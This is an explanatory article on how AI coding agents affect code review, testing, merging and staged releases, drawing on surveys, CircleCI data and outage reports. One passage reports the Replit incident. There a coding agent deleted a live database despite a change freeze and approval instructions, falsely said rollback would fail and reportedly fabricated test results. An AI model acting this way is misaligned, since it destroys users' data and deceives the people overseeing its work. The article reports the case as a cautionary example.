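The most common remedy is to have another AI system read the change first. It usually starts as soon as the pull request opens, posts comments on specific lines within minutes and may also summarise the change for the human reviewer. Of the 655 firms, 79.1% have adopted such a tool, but people still write most of the reviews and comments.

At the company that had to double its output, automated review covered more pull requests than human review within months of the mandate. Automated accounts produced about 38% of all recorded review events. The wider coverage removed the risk of a change merging without any review, but it is weak evidence of how many faults the tools find.

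Respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey said that AI review helps with quality and speed. They used it to understand unfamiliar changes, decide which parts deserved attention, and generate comments. But respondents who used it did not find it any easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests. The tools may not save much time, since somebody still has to read their comments and decide which are right. Or the most overloaded teams may have been the first to adopt them. The survey was taken at one moment, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

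The timing of the automated review may matter more than its quality. If the tool runs after the pull request opens, the author and the reviewer get its comments at the same time, and the reviewer may start on code that the author is about to change. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go back and forth with an AI reviewer before submitting. Their respondents rated shifting work from reviewers back to authors among the most helpful strategies they had tried, along with more organisational support for reviewers. One useful form of support is to write down the unwritten rules of a codebase so that AI tools can apply them, for example that every refund must keep the same number when it is retried.

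### Automatic approval and review by risk

A bolder step is to let some changes merge without human approval. A company sets rules for which changes count as low risk, such as a correction to a help page or an update to an internal report. A program approves pull requests that meet the rules and pass the tests, and a person reviews the rest.

If the team that receives 9.5 changes a day could take a fifth of them out of the queue, the average time in review would fall from two days to less than half a day. In practice the saving would be smaller, because the changes removed would be low-risk ones, which reviewers mostly finished in a few minutes anyway. The long reviews, which cause most of the queue, would remain.

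A company can also easily fool itself about whether review has improved. Woodruff points out that it can make review faster with smaller changes and better tests, or only make it look faster by raising the limit for automatic approval and setting targets for time to merge. Time to approval falls either way. To tell the two apart, the company would need to compare the failure rates of automatically approved changes with those of similar changes that people read. It could do this with little extra work by sending a small random sample of its low-risk changes to a human reviewer anyway.

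*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) extends the idea from two classes to a sliding scale. How closely to read a change should depend on how much damage it could do, how long the code will live and how many people will have to understand it. A developer working alone on a product with no users yet should review differently from a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. The payment company's partial refund feature moves money and will stay in use for years, so two people who know the ledger ought to read the code properly. The developer's dashboard of refunds by country could merge after an automatic check, since a wrong figure there would mislead a few colleagues for a day or two.

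Sorting changes by how much review they need is hard. A two-line edit to a shared function that rounds currency may look trivial, but the refund code depends on that function. It is therefore safer to sort changes by which parts of the system they can affect than by their length or the agent's description of them. Newman and colleagues' interviewees thought that directing reviewers' attention this way would free them for the important questions, but this is opinion, not a measured gain.

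### Smaller changes

Developers have long been advised to break up large pull requests. Agents make that advice easier to follow, but also easier to ignore. Woodruff suggests generating half as much code, limiting the size of each change, and having authors review their agent's work before anyone else does.

The Google figures suggest that splitting large changes may not, by itself, speed up review much. If a large change takes five hours to approve and a typical one just under four, cutting the large one into five would not make approval five times faster. Much of that time is presumably spent waiting, and each of the five small changes may have to wait separately. Splitting is more likely to improve the quality of review, because a reviewer can keep 80 lines in mind but will probably skim 800.

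Splitting work into smaller pull requests also reduces the time saved by chains, where a person checks only the last of several steps that an agent has done in a row. That saving depends on checking taking the same time however much the agent has done. This may be true of a finished web page, where the reviewer can look at the result, but it is much less true of payment code, which the reviewer has to read. So a sensible size for a pull request depends on whether the reviewer can judge it by what it does or has to read the code.

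### When the model that writes also reviews

A second reader is useful largely because they make different mistakes from the first. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent puts a serious fault into one change in ten. If a reviewer misses 30% of those faults, three changes in a hundred ship with one. If the reviewer tends to miss exactly what the agent got wrong, and so overlooks 80%, eight in a hundred do. This second reviewer may be just as good at finding faults in general.

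A model that reviews its own code may miss a bug because it repeats the mistake that caused it. For example, if it wrongly assumes that the card network ignores repeated refunds, it will leave out the unique number that identifies each refund, write a test that never sends a repeat, and find nothing missing when it reviews the change. A human reviewer may not know how the card network behaves either, but is less likely to make the same mistake.

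Self-review can still help. Many faults are slips, such as a case the agent planned to handle but left out, and a fresh session of the same model can find those because it starts without the first session's assumptions about what is finished. A model from a different company should help more, though it may have the same bad habits if it was trained on much of the same public code. Newman and colleagues cite studies which found that human and AI review comments tend to complement each other, which is a good reason to keep both on important code.

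AI review would have other drawbacks even if it caught every fault. Half of Newman and colleagues' respondents said that review has become less valuable for learning new ways to write code, and 28% disagreed. Newman and colleagues also cite a finding by Alami and colleagues that AI review tools weaken a team's sense of shared responsibility, partly because nobody owes a machine a careful review in return.

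A company that hands its reviews to agents may not notice these losses for a year or more, because the people who approved the first partial refund still know how the ledger works and can step in when an AI reviewer gets something wrong. But they learned the ledger partly by reviewing changes to it. If only two people understand the payment code today and neither reads the changes any more, there may eventually be nobody who can review the difficult ones.

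## Testing and combining changes

Reviewing needs people's attention, but most testing runs on machines, so this stage should cope best with a large increase in new code. The refund example allows ten hours for it, and machine time is a small part of that. The median run takes 2.2 minutes, according to *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), the annual report from CircleCI, which sells a continuous integration service. Most of the ten hours is spent working out why a run failed, fixing the code and trying again.

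### How continuous integration works

When a developer or an agent uploads commits to a branch, a server copies the project onto a clean machine, builds the program and runs the checks. CircleCI calls this sequence a workflow. The quick checks usually come first. A unit test runs one small piece of code, with stand-ins for everything outside it. An integration test runs several parts together, such as the refund code and a real database. Once the change is merged into the main branch, the server runs the checks again on the combined code.

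The second run is necessary because the main branch keeps changing. Suppose the refund branch passes its tests on Monday and 12 other changes merge before Wednesday. Nobody has yet tested the refund code with those 12 changes. If the refund branch merges without a second run and the combination fails, the main branch is broken. Everyone who starts new work from it inherits the fault, and releases usually stop until someone fixes it.

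Many companies prevent this with a merge queue, which tests each approved change on top of those ahead of it and merges it only if it passes. If the checks take half an hour, a queue that handles one change at a time can merge at most 48 a day. Companies with more changes than that test them in batches.

If each change has a 2% chance of breaking the shared code, a batch of ten untested changes passes 82% of the time (0.98 to the power of ten), and a batch of fifty passes only 36% of the time. Batching can still save machine time, even if the company tests each change separately whenever a batch fails. A batch of ten then needs one run if it passes and 11 if it fails, which averages 2.8 runs instead of ten. A batch of fifty averages 33 runs, because nearly two in three fail.

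Batching saves fewer test runs when changes are more likely to break. If each change has a 5% chance of breaking, a batch of ten needs five runs on average, almost twice as many as before. At 30%, batching saves almost nothing.

### Unreliable tests

Flaky tests sometimes fail even though nothing is wrong with the code, perhaps because a machine was slow that day. If a project has 2,000 tests and each fails this way once in 10,000 runs, about 18% of runs of the full test suite will contain at least one false alarm. With 4,000 tests, the figure is 33%.

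Agents seem to make test suites grow faster. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 114,134 pull requests merged into 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request added tests were about 1.5 times as high when an agent had visibly taken part. The odds that it modified existing tests were about 30% lower, and agents' pull requests deleted tests less often too. (Some of the "human" pull requests probably involved agents that left no trace, so the real differences may be larger.)

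More tests can help, but somebody has to maintain them and run them for every later change. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which coding agents could repair failing tests, but did worst with tests that still passed and no longer checked the right behaviour. Agents respond to failures, and an outdated test that passes doesn't produce one.

Teams usually rerun flaky tests. This is sensible when a test failed because the machine was slow, but bugs that depend on timing also cause intermittent failures. A team used to rerunning failed tests may rerun one until it passes and miss a real bug.

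The volume of changes can strain even the companies that build the agents. According to an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in a June 2026 talk that writing code and tests rarely slows the team down any more, but that verification, review and security do. She singled out continuous integration as a system that can struggle to keep up.

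### Changes that collide

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) divides conflicts between two changes into textual, build and semantic conflicts. In a textual conflict, both changes edit the same lines, or one edits a file that the other deletes. The version control system detects the conflict and blocks the merge until someone decides what the code should be. In a build conflict, the text merges cleanly but the program no longer compiles. This can happen when one developer adds a currency parameter to the function that calculates fees while another writes new code that calls the function without it.

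A semantic conflict passes both of those checks. Suppose one developer lets shops make several partial refunds on a payment. The same day, a colleague changes the code to close a payment's record after any refund. Each change works alone, but together they make any refund after the first fail. Only a test that makes two refunds on the same payment in the combined code will find the problem.

Xu and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in 2,807 public projects. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project. That figure is somewhat inflated, because pull requests that were never closed count as open until the end of the data. They then tried merging 716 overlapping pairs, taking no more than one pair of each kind from a project. Textual conflicts occurred in 19.8% of the pairs from the same brand of agent and 41.7% of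 the pairs from different brands, though different brands rarely worked on the same project at once. Over 40% of the conflicts were about whether a file should exist, or arose because each agent had created its own version of the file.

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested merging 107,026 agent-written pull requests into the main code and found conflicts in 27.67%. The rate was about 10% for changes of around two lines and nearly 30% for changes of around 25 lines. The sample includes only pull requests that were still open or had been closed without being merged, so the rate for merged ones is probably lower. The study didn't run the same test on human-written changes, so we can't tell whether agents' changes conflict more often than people's.

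When more changes are open at once, more pairs of them can conflict. Ten open changes make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. The 655 firms that Chen and Stratton studied had roughly 2.1 times as many changes in review after adopting agents, which means about 4.4 times as many pairs.

Agents working at the same time can also duplicate each other's work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), a study of more than 33,000 agent-written pull requests, found that duplicates, build failures and unwanted features account for most rejections of properly reviewed pull requests.

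Similar conflicts arise between services in separate codebases, where no merge brings the changes together. Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, describe a system of small services that they built by prompting an AI tool. When the tool regenerated one service, it changed how that service checked users' identity, and the services depending on it began refusing requests. In another case, a regenerated service used different names for the same data. Such problems took many hours to fix. A contract test, which checks that one service still sends what another expects, would probably have caught both problems quickly.

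### CircleCI's figures for 2026

CircleCI can see how often its customers' checks run and how often they fail. Its annual report, announced on 18 February (CircleCI, 2026), uses data from 28.7 million workflow runs in September 2025. The consultancy Thoughtworks sponsored the report, according to CircleCI's page *The new reality of software delivery*. CircleCI also sells tools for the problems the report describes.

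Average throughput, the number of workflow runs per day, rose by 59% in a year. This average covers all branches, and a few very large customers pull it up. The busiest ran about 136,000 workflows a day, about ten times as many as the busiest customer the year before. The 7% fall in throughput on the main branch is the change for the median team, so it isn't directly comparable with the 59% rise, though writers often set the two side by side, as the O'Reilly article does. Feature branches, in the table, hold unfinished changes.

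| Change in daily runs over the year to September 2025 | All branches | Feature branches | Main branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median team | +4.3% | +15.2% | −6.8% |
| 90th percentile | +47.2% | +49.3% | +1.0% |
| 95th percentile | +96.8% | +85.1% | +26.2% |

(CircleCI seems to have ranked the teams separately for each column, so the first column need not lie between the other two.)

For the median team, activity on unfinished work grew by 15% while activity on the main branch fell. On the main branch, 70.8% of runs succeeded, the lowest share in more than five years. The typical team took 72 minutes to get from a failed run back to a passing one, 13% longer than a year earlier, though on the main branch alone the time fell slightly to 59 minutes. CircleCI calculates that a team making five changes a day loses an extra 250 hours a year if its success rate falls from 90% to 70% and each repair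 takes an hour.

In the blog post *More code, less delivery*, Rob Bowley points out that a run of the checks is neither a deployment nor a finished feature. Bowley considers the feature-branch counts close to meaningless as a measure of throughput, because work on those branches hasn't been merged yet. An agent that uploads its work six times before the checks pass starts six runs for one change. The main-branch figure is more useful, but it can fall for harmless reasons, such as a team merging fewer, larger changes. CircleCI also doesn't know which code came from AI, so its explanation of the trend is partly a guess.

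On 8 July, CircleCI (2026) published a shorter follow-up report on data from March, when the success rate on the main branch had risen to 76.7%. The median team's runs had increased 7.7% in a year on feature branches and were flat on main. According to CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery report* (2026), the median team ran 3.9 workflows on feature branches for each one on main, and spent 13% more on computing for each change it shipped than a year before. The 20 customers with the busiest main branches ran 1.3 workflows on feature branches for each one on main, and had cut their computing cost per change by 31%.

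Those 20 still spent 62% more in total. CircleCI attributes the increase to their shipping more changes, but 72% more changes at 31% less each would raise the bill by only 19%. The rest presumably came from runs that the estimate leaves out. About a third of this group's activity starts from something other than a code upload, such as a nightly schedule.

The third report came out in October and covers more than 22 million workflow runs from August. CircleCI's newsletter summarises it in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026). Success rates on the main branch had recovered further from their low, runs were finishing faster, and developers were repairing a broken main branch sooner. But since the first report, the number of workflows active on a typical day had grown by 40% on feature branches and only 17% on main. The median main-branch workflow still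 ran about 1.7 times a day, while the 95th-percentile workflow ran 10.4 times as often, up from 9.1 times as often a quarter earlier.

Confident Commit's explanation is that companies use their extra capacity to start more work, not to finish more. By Little's law, if a team has twice as many changes in progress but completes no more each week, each change takes twice as long on average. This explanation fits the numbers, but CircleCI counts runs, not unfinished changes. New customers could also account for some of the growth on both kinds of branch.

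The recovery suggests that part of the strain at the start of the year was temporary. The data don't show why it eased. Better models may be one reason, and they may also help with repairs. In November, *Benchmarking AI models across CI/CD stages* (Dias, 2026) reported a CircleCI test of 15 models on 1,800 diagnoses of failed runs. Seven models tied for first, and the most expensive model cost 48 times as much as the cheapest. The tie may mean that the problems were too easy to separate the best models, but it also suggests that diagnosing a routine failure no longer requires the most expensive model.

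### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

Higher success rates are an improvement only if the tests check the right things. A test compares the result of running some code with the answer the test's author expects. An agent that writes both the code and the test may make the same mistake in both, just as it may miss its own bug in review.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models solve short Python problems and kept faulty solutions whose faults were hard to expose. They then asked the same models to write tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code, as happens when a developer says "now add some tests", found about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a new conversation, where the model saw only the task description, found 25%. Telling the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not eliminate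 the difference.

Coverage, the usual measure of how thorough tests are, is the share of the code's lines that the tests run. It was above 95% in both arrangements, so it did not reveal the problem. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also found that coverage was only weakly related to finding bugs when the models had seen faulty code. A test can run a faulty line and still pass. Milanese and colleagues found no difference in how well tests covered agents' and people's changes in the 95 projects they could build, but this is therefore only mildly reassuring.

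The problem also affects real software. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) gave 11 models 318 pieces of Java code containing bugs from open-source projects. Of the tests the models wrote, 3.84% required the buggy behaviour and 2.98% exposed it. When the models saw the repaired code instead, the figures were 0.46% and 8.51%. Models that reason at length before answering were misled more often than the others, and the models that wrote the best tests from correct code tended to be misled most by faulty code.

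The repaired code does not exist yet when the tests are written, so Zhao and colleagues had the model first describe what the code was meant to do, then write tests from that description with the code hidden. On average, the number of pieces of code in which at least one test exposed the bug rose from 45 to 73, but more than three-quarters of the bugs still went undetected.

These models are small or more than a year old, and the agents of late 2026 surely do better. The effect probably persists, though, because it comes from letting the code influence the expected answer. Writing the tests first, from the specification, takes little effort and avoids this problem. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that expected answers written from a specification catch more faults, but people still had to check them.

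Another idea is to have agents write the program several times and compare the results. This depends on the attempts going wrong in different places, but they often go wrong in the same ones. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs that seemed to fail in different ways frequently had the same underlying fault.

### A customer charged twice

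Unit tests probably can't find the payment company's most expensive mistakes. Suppose an agent writes the code that charges a customer £60 for a coat.

1. The service asks the card network for £60 and waits up to ten seconds for a reply.
2. The card network takes the money after eight seconds, but its reply gets lost on the way back.
3. The ten seconds run out. The service doesn't know whether the payment went through, so it sends the request again.
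4. The agent's code doesn't attach a unique key to the request, so the card network treats the second request as a new purchase and takes another £60.
5. This time the reply arrives, and the service records one order, paid once.

The service's own records look perfect. The customer has paid £120.

The agent wrote a unit test for the retry code. A stand-in for the card network reports a timeout on the first call and a success on the second, and the test checks that the service tried again and marked the order as paid. The test passes and runs every line of that code. But in the stand-in, a timeout means no money moved, the same wrong assumption that led the agent to leave out the key. An integration test against the card network's practice system would probably pass too, because replies from a practice system nearly always arrive.

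To catch the fault, a test needs a simulated card network that keeps its own ledger. The simulated network takes the money but withholds the reply. Once the service has finished, the test checks that the ledger shows exactly one charge for the order. The test would also catch code that has a key but creates a new one for each attempt, a mistake that a reviewer could miss in a tidy-looking change. The test has to count charges in the ledger because the service's own records are wrong in the same way as its code.

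An agent could write this test in minutes, but somebody has to think of the case and ask for it. No team will list every case by hand, because a reply can go missing between any two parts of the system, a machine can stop halfway through saving a record, and two such failures can happen at once.

### Searching for faults automatically

Database engineers have developed methods for searching through such failures, and the most practical is deterministic simulation. The whole system runs inside one program that controls the clock, the network and the disks. A random number, called the seed, determines which messages get lost and which machines stop. The same seed always produces the same sequence of events, so anyone can replay a failure exactly. After each run, the simulator checks the invariants, which are rules that must always hold. For the payment company, one invariant would be that no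 order is charged twice.

A formal specification describes the design mathematically, as a set of possible states and the steps between them. A program called a model checker tries every order of steps for a small version of the system. For the payment service, it would soon find the sequence in which the network charges the card, the reply is lost and the service retries. But it checks only the design, so if the specification used the same key for every attempt at a payment and the agent's code created a new key each time, the model checker would not detect the error.

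Consistency checkers send requests to a real group of machines, record the replies, and look for an order of events on a single machine that could have produced them all. If no such order exists, the machines have contradicted each other, perhaps by showing an old balance after confirming a refund. A consistency checker might well miss the double charge, because two £60 purchases in a row are consistent unless a rule forbids them.

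In *Closing the verification loop*, Keles, Menon and colleagues describe how they used all of these at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, to let agents build two large systems. The first, redis-rust, was a replacement for Redis, a popular database that keeps its data in memory. One agent produced a working version in a few hours. It passed its tests, but many details were subtly wrong, so the engineers added one kind of check after another, each to catch something the previous ones had missed. The second system, Helix, does the job of Kafka, which passes streams of messages between programs. For Helix, the engineers wrote down the invariants before the agents wrote any code.

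| Check | What it caught | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A simple lookup table that runs alongside and compares replies (redis-rust) | Basic wrong answers, but nothing that depends on timing | not given |
| Formal specification (Helix) | Ambiguities in the design | 2 minutes to read |
| Simulation with injected faults (Helix) | Loss of data after a disk error | about 5 seconds |
| Model checking and limited proofs of the code (Helix) | no example given | 30 to 60 seconds each |
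| Consistency checker (redis-rust) | A speed improvement that broke consistency | not given |

The simulator was most useful for finding the bug that lost data in Helix. Helix keeps recent messages in memory until it has saved them to disk, but the agent's code cleared the memory before saving. If the disk failed at that moment, the messages were lost and Helix did not try to save them again. Unit tests don't find such faults, though Keles and colleagues think a reviewer might have caught this one on a good day. They first ran the simulator with 500 seeds for each component, and later with 10 million across all components.

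### What the stronger checks cost

These checks take little enough machine time to run on every change, but they take more of people's time. Keles and colleagues estimate that stating the rules precisely takes two to three times the mental effort of writing the code. If that effort came on top of the writing, it could use up everything the agent had saved on the partial refund alone. The engineers also had to strengthen the simulator, set targets and approve changes to the overall design.

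They argue that agents have nonetheless made formal methods worthwhile for more systems. These methods used to take specialists months, so only systems where failure would do great damage could justify them. Agents can now write the specifications, simulators and proofs as they work, and a rule written once can be used to check every later change. The last point is convincing, because a payment service will always need the rule against double charging, whoever edits the code.

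The rest of the claim needs more evidence than Datadog gives. Keles and colleagues don't report how long the two systems would have taken with ordinary tests, or without agents. Both systems ran in staging, a test environment separate from the live product. Datadog also sells monitoring, so it benefits from the conclusion that agents need a lot of monitoring.

Rules that nobody writes down also go unchecked. The first version of redis-rust used eight times as much memory as Redis, and the engineers learned this only when they ran it on real traffic. The agent then cut memory use by 87% within minutes, to roughly the same level as Redis. Research on tests suggests that when the agent writes both the rules and the code, the code may influence the rules. Keles and colleagues partly avoid this risk by deriving the specifications from design documents, independently of the code, and by having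 people review the rules.

Most teams don't work this way yet. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 agent-written pull requests meant to make software faster or leaner with the same number written by people, up to June 2026. Among the pull requests that offered evidence that the change worked, 46.1% of the agents' and 57.2% of people's used benchmarks, though the gap had closed by the end of the period. In both groups, about half of the pull requests with evidence included no performance measurement, even though speed is one of the easiest things to measure about a program.

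There is good evidence that agents can use these methods, but little that the methods have shortened this stage for anyone. The effect probably depends on how much of the testing setup already exists. A company that builds a simulated card network just to test the partial refund will spend far more than ten hours on testing. If it already has one, it only needs to add the rule that refunds on a payment never total more than the customer paid. The agent can then check that rule under thousands of simulated failures before a colleague starts to read the code.

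## Releasing changes to running systems

Once a colleague has approved the partial refund, the company still has to release it to real shops. The refund example allows 25 hours for this, nearly all of it spent waiting to see how the new version behaves. Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains that testing can't replace the wait because real use is stranger than even the most ambitious tests, and because a new part can change how the old system around it behaves.

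Changes also cause many of the problems in running systems. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook on running services, attributes most incidents at the company to new software or new settings. Microsoft says change is the main cause of reliability problems in its Azure cloud, apart from common hardware failures. Releasing more changes therefore creates more chances to break something, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code.

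### How a staged rollout works

CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for food deliveries, built its own rollout system. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, describe how it works:

1. The system starts some extra copies of a service. Some run the new version (the canary), and the rest run the old version (the control).
2. It sends a small share of real requests, such as 1%, to each group. All other requests go to the existing copies.
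3. It compares the two groups on measures such as failed requests, response times and memory use.
4. If the canary does clearly worse, the system rolls back quickly.
5. If the canary still looks healthy after a longer wait, the system moves the remaining requests to the new version.

The control group needs freshly started copies because a program often runs differently in its first few minutes. Comparing the canary with copies that had been running for days could make startup effects look like effects of the new version. Google also warns against comparing a service before and after a release, because Monday's traffic differs from Sunday's.

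Companies usually add stages between the canary and the full rollout. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, which advertises a rollout tool, the first stage can detect only severe faults, such as a fivefold rise in crashes. Later stages, at 10% or 50% of users, allow finer comparisons.

The canary's results need their own chart, because anyone watching only the overall error rate might miss a fault. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the error rate for the whole service rises by one percentage point.

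Before CloudKitchens had its canary system, bad deployments triggered more than 75% of its outages. In the third quarter of 2025, the system blocked more than 1,100 bad releases, though not all of them would have harmed customers. Other companies may gain less. According to *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, the navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

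Developers can also use a feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off while it runs. The payment company could install the partial refund code on every machine with the feature switched off, then turn it on for ten shops. AWS points out that if something goes wrong, a company can turn the feature off without rolling back. But ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations of settings, more than developers will test.

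Some companies also limit the total damage that releases may do. Google argues that 100% is never the right target for reliability. A service that receives 1,000 requests a second handles about 2.6 billion a month. If the company aims for 99.8% of them to succeed, it allows 5.2 million failures a month, which is its error budget. A normal error rate of 0.1% uses up half of that. A release that fails one request in five would use up the other half in less than four hours if every customer had it, but would take 15 days on a 1% canary.

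When the budget runs out, a company that follows this practice stops releasing new features until the service is reliable enough again. If agents write code that fails more often, the budget will run out sooner.

### How long the canary has to run

Suppose the service sends 1% of its 1,000 requests a second to the canary and another 1% to the control group. Each group then receives ten requests a second. The usual formula for the number of requests each group needs is:

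n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the normal error rate and p₂ is the higher rate the company wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a new version no different from the old one triggers a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂.

Detecting an increase in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 requests in each group, or 39 minutes. Detecting an increase to only 0.11% takes about 1.65 million requests in each group, or 46 hours. The smaller increase still matters because it means about 8,600 more failures a day at full traffic.

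The formula doesn't depend on who wrote the code. An agent may finish a change in a minute, but customers don't send requests any faster. A company with good reason to trust its agents' code could accept weaker evidence, as it could for a trusted engineer's, but it would be taking more risk to shorten the wait.

Sending more traffic to the new version shortens the wait:

| | 1% of traffic | 10% of traffic |
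|---|---|---|
| Time to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 39 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Time to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% | 46 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Failed requests if the new version fails completely and rollback takes five minutes | 3,000 | 30,000 |

When the error rate doubles, the larger canary does no extra harm, because about 24 more requests than usual fail with either canary before the company has enough evidence. A larger canary is more dangerous when a fault is severe, because stopping a release takes minutes however obvious the fault is, and a larger canary harms more customers in that time.

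New Relic, which sells monitoring software, reports that the Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič describes designing a canary release as balancing its duration, its size and the choice of measures. A company can start with a 1% canary to find severe faults, then expand it to 10% to look for subtle ones.

These times are minimums because the formula assumes that requests fail independently. Failures often come in clusters, for example when one shop's broken system sends the same bad request 500 times. A canary then needs more traffic before the company can tell a real fault from chance.

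Most features also get much less traffic than the service as a whole. If shops make one refund a second, a 1% canary handles 36 an hour, or 900 in 25 hours. If 1% of refunds normally fail, 900 refunds are enough to detect a rise to nearly 3%, but not a much smaller rise.

Amazon's waits are similar in length. Graphite, which sells code review software, quotes an Amazon article saying that a typical release waits at least one hour after its first machine in each group, at least 12 hours after the first group of regions, and at least two to four hours after each later group. A release with one of the one-hour waits and four later groups would wait at least 21 to 29 hours in total. Amazon also requires a minimum number of requests, because an hour with few requests provides little evidence.

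### Delays that more traffic can't shorten

Some faults appear only after a program has run for a while. A program with a memory leak keeps taking memory without releasing it. If it leaks 50 megabytes an hour on a machine with 2,000 to spare, it crashes after 40 hours, long after a 39-minute canary has passed. A larger canary will reveal the leak sooner if the program leaks a little memory with each request, but not if it leaks with each tick of an internal clock.

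Other faults appear only at certain times. If the payment company sends shops their statements on the first of the month, a mistake in how the statements count partial refunds may take weeks to appear. Google notes that performance problems typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at three in the morning may miss them. For jobs such as video encoding, the canary has to run at least as long as one job.

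Outside organisations cause further delays. Apple and Google review phone apps before publishing them, which can take from a few hours to several days. Once an app is published, the developer can't put the old version back on phones that have already updated, and has to submit a repaired version instead. Many developers therefore put new app features behind a flag they can switch off from their own servers.

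Medical device makers usually wait much longer. In the United States, they need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before making a software change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and the review normally takes months. The agency can also clear a plan for future changes in advance, which saves time if those changes stay within the plan. Agents might help prepare the documents, but the agency still needs time to examine them.

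Many companies also have change freezes, when they allow hardly any releases. Retailers often have one before their busiest shopping weeks. Lumigo (2020), which sells monitoring tools, says that Amazon's release systems can restrict releases to certain hours. If the payment company freezes changes for six weeks, a partial refund feature finished on the first day waits six weeks, whether the code took 30 hours to write or one. Writing code faster also leaves the company with a larger backlog to release safely after the freeze.

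### What a rollback can't undo

Developers can keep stored data readable after a rollback by splitting a database change into several releases. For the partial refund, the first release would add a list of refunds while still updating the old single amount. The second would start reading from the list. The third would delete the old amount once the company was sure it would not need to roll back.

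The company can reverse the first two releases without losing data. But each rollout takes 25 hours and has to finish before the next begins, so the three take 75 hours. An agent could write the code for all three in one session, so writing code faster would save almost none of that time.

Faulty code caused an outage at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, by damaging its data. Developers merged a clean-up task on 5 February 2026 and deployed it on 20 February. The task was meant to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted. Because of a mistake in its request for the list of blocks to remove, it received every customer's blocks and began deleting them all, which cut those customers off from the internet.

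*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a task that withdrew about 1,100 blocks of IP addresses, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare. It would have withdrawn more if it hadn't worked through them gradually. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, but restoring the last blocks took more than four hours longer. Nobody noticed the fault in the two weeks between merging and deployment because nobody had run the code on realistic data. The account does not mention AI.

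AI was the direct cause of a better-known incident in July 2025, when a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database (Fortune, 2025). Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using the agent to build an application. The agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies, despite a declared freeze on changes and instructions to do nothing without approval.

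The freeze evidently depended on the agent following instructions. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the live database while building the application, so no technical barrier stopped it. A staged rollout would not have helped either, because the agent changed the data directly, without releasing anything.

The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, the agent also made up test results and data.

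Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one, improving its rollback tools and building a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit now says that the agent can't modify the live database. But when a user publishes an application, Replit applies to the live database any structural changes the agent made in development, including deleted columns and tables. An agent's mistake could still delete live data if the user publishes without checking. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) recommends requiring separate approval for any deployment that alters stored data, and rehearsing the recovery.

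Lemkin's data could be restored from a copy, but a copy can't undo a mistaken payment or message. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, similarly points out that when an agent changes its own settings, restoring the earlier ones does not reverse what the agent did in the meantime.

Reverting software that controls machines also cannot undo harm it has already caused. In October 2021, Tesla sent a test version of its driver-assistance software to some owners, and some cars gave false collision warnings or braked unexpectedly. Tesla withdrew the version within about a day and later recalled nearly 12,000 cars. It knew of no crashes, but if a car had braked suddenly and been hit by a lorry, reinstalling the old version would not have undone the collision. Changes to such software warrant a smaller canary release and a longer wait before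 wider release than a change to a button's colour.

### Changes that went everywhere at once

Companies that release new software in stages sometimes send out settings and data all at once. On 18 November 2025, many websites that use Cloudflare showed error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in access permissions for one of its databases. The company was making that change gradually, but a program used the database to build a file every few minutes for its bot-detection system. Cloudflare sent this file to every machine on its network because attackers change tactics quickly.

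The new permissions made the program list many items twice, which doubled the size of the file. The software that read the file had a fixed size limit and crashed when the file exceeded it.

The gradual database change made the fault harder to diagnose. While only some of the database's machines had the new permissions, the program sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This made engineers suspect an attack.

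On 5 December, Cloudflare rushed to protect customers from a security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It rolled out the main change gradually, but the change didn't work with an internal testing tool. Engineers turned the tool off through a different system, which sends settings to all servers within seconds. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for many years. According to Cloudflare (2025), the bug affected about 28% of the web traffic it handles for roughly 25 minutes.

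Neither account mentions AI-written code, although the November file was an input to a machine-learning model. The December bug is too old for a coding agent to have written it.

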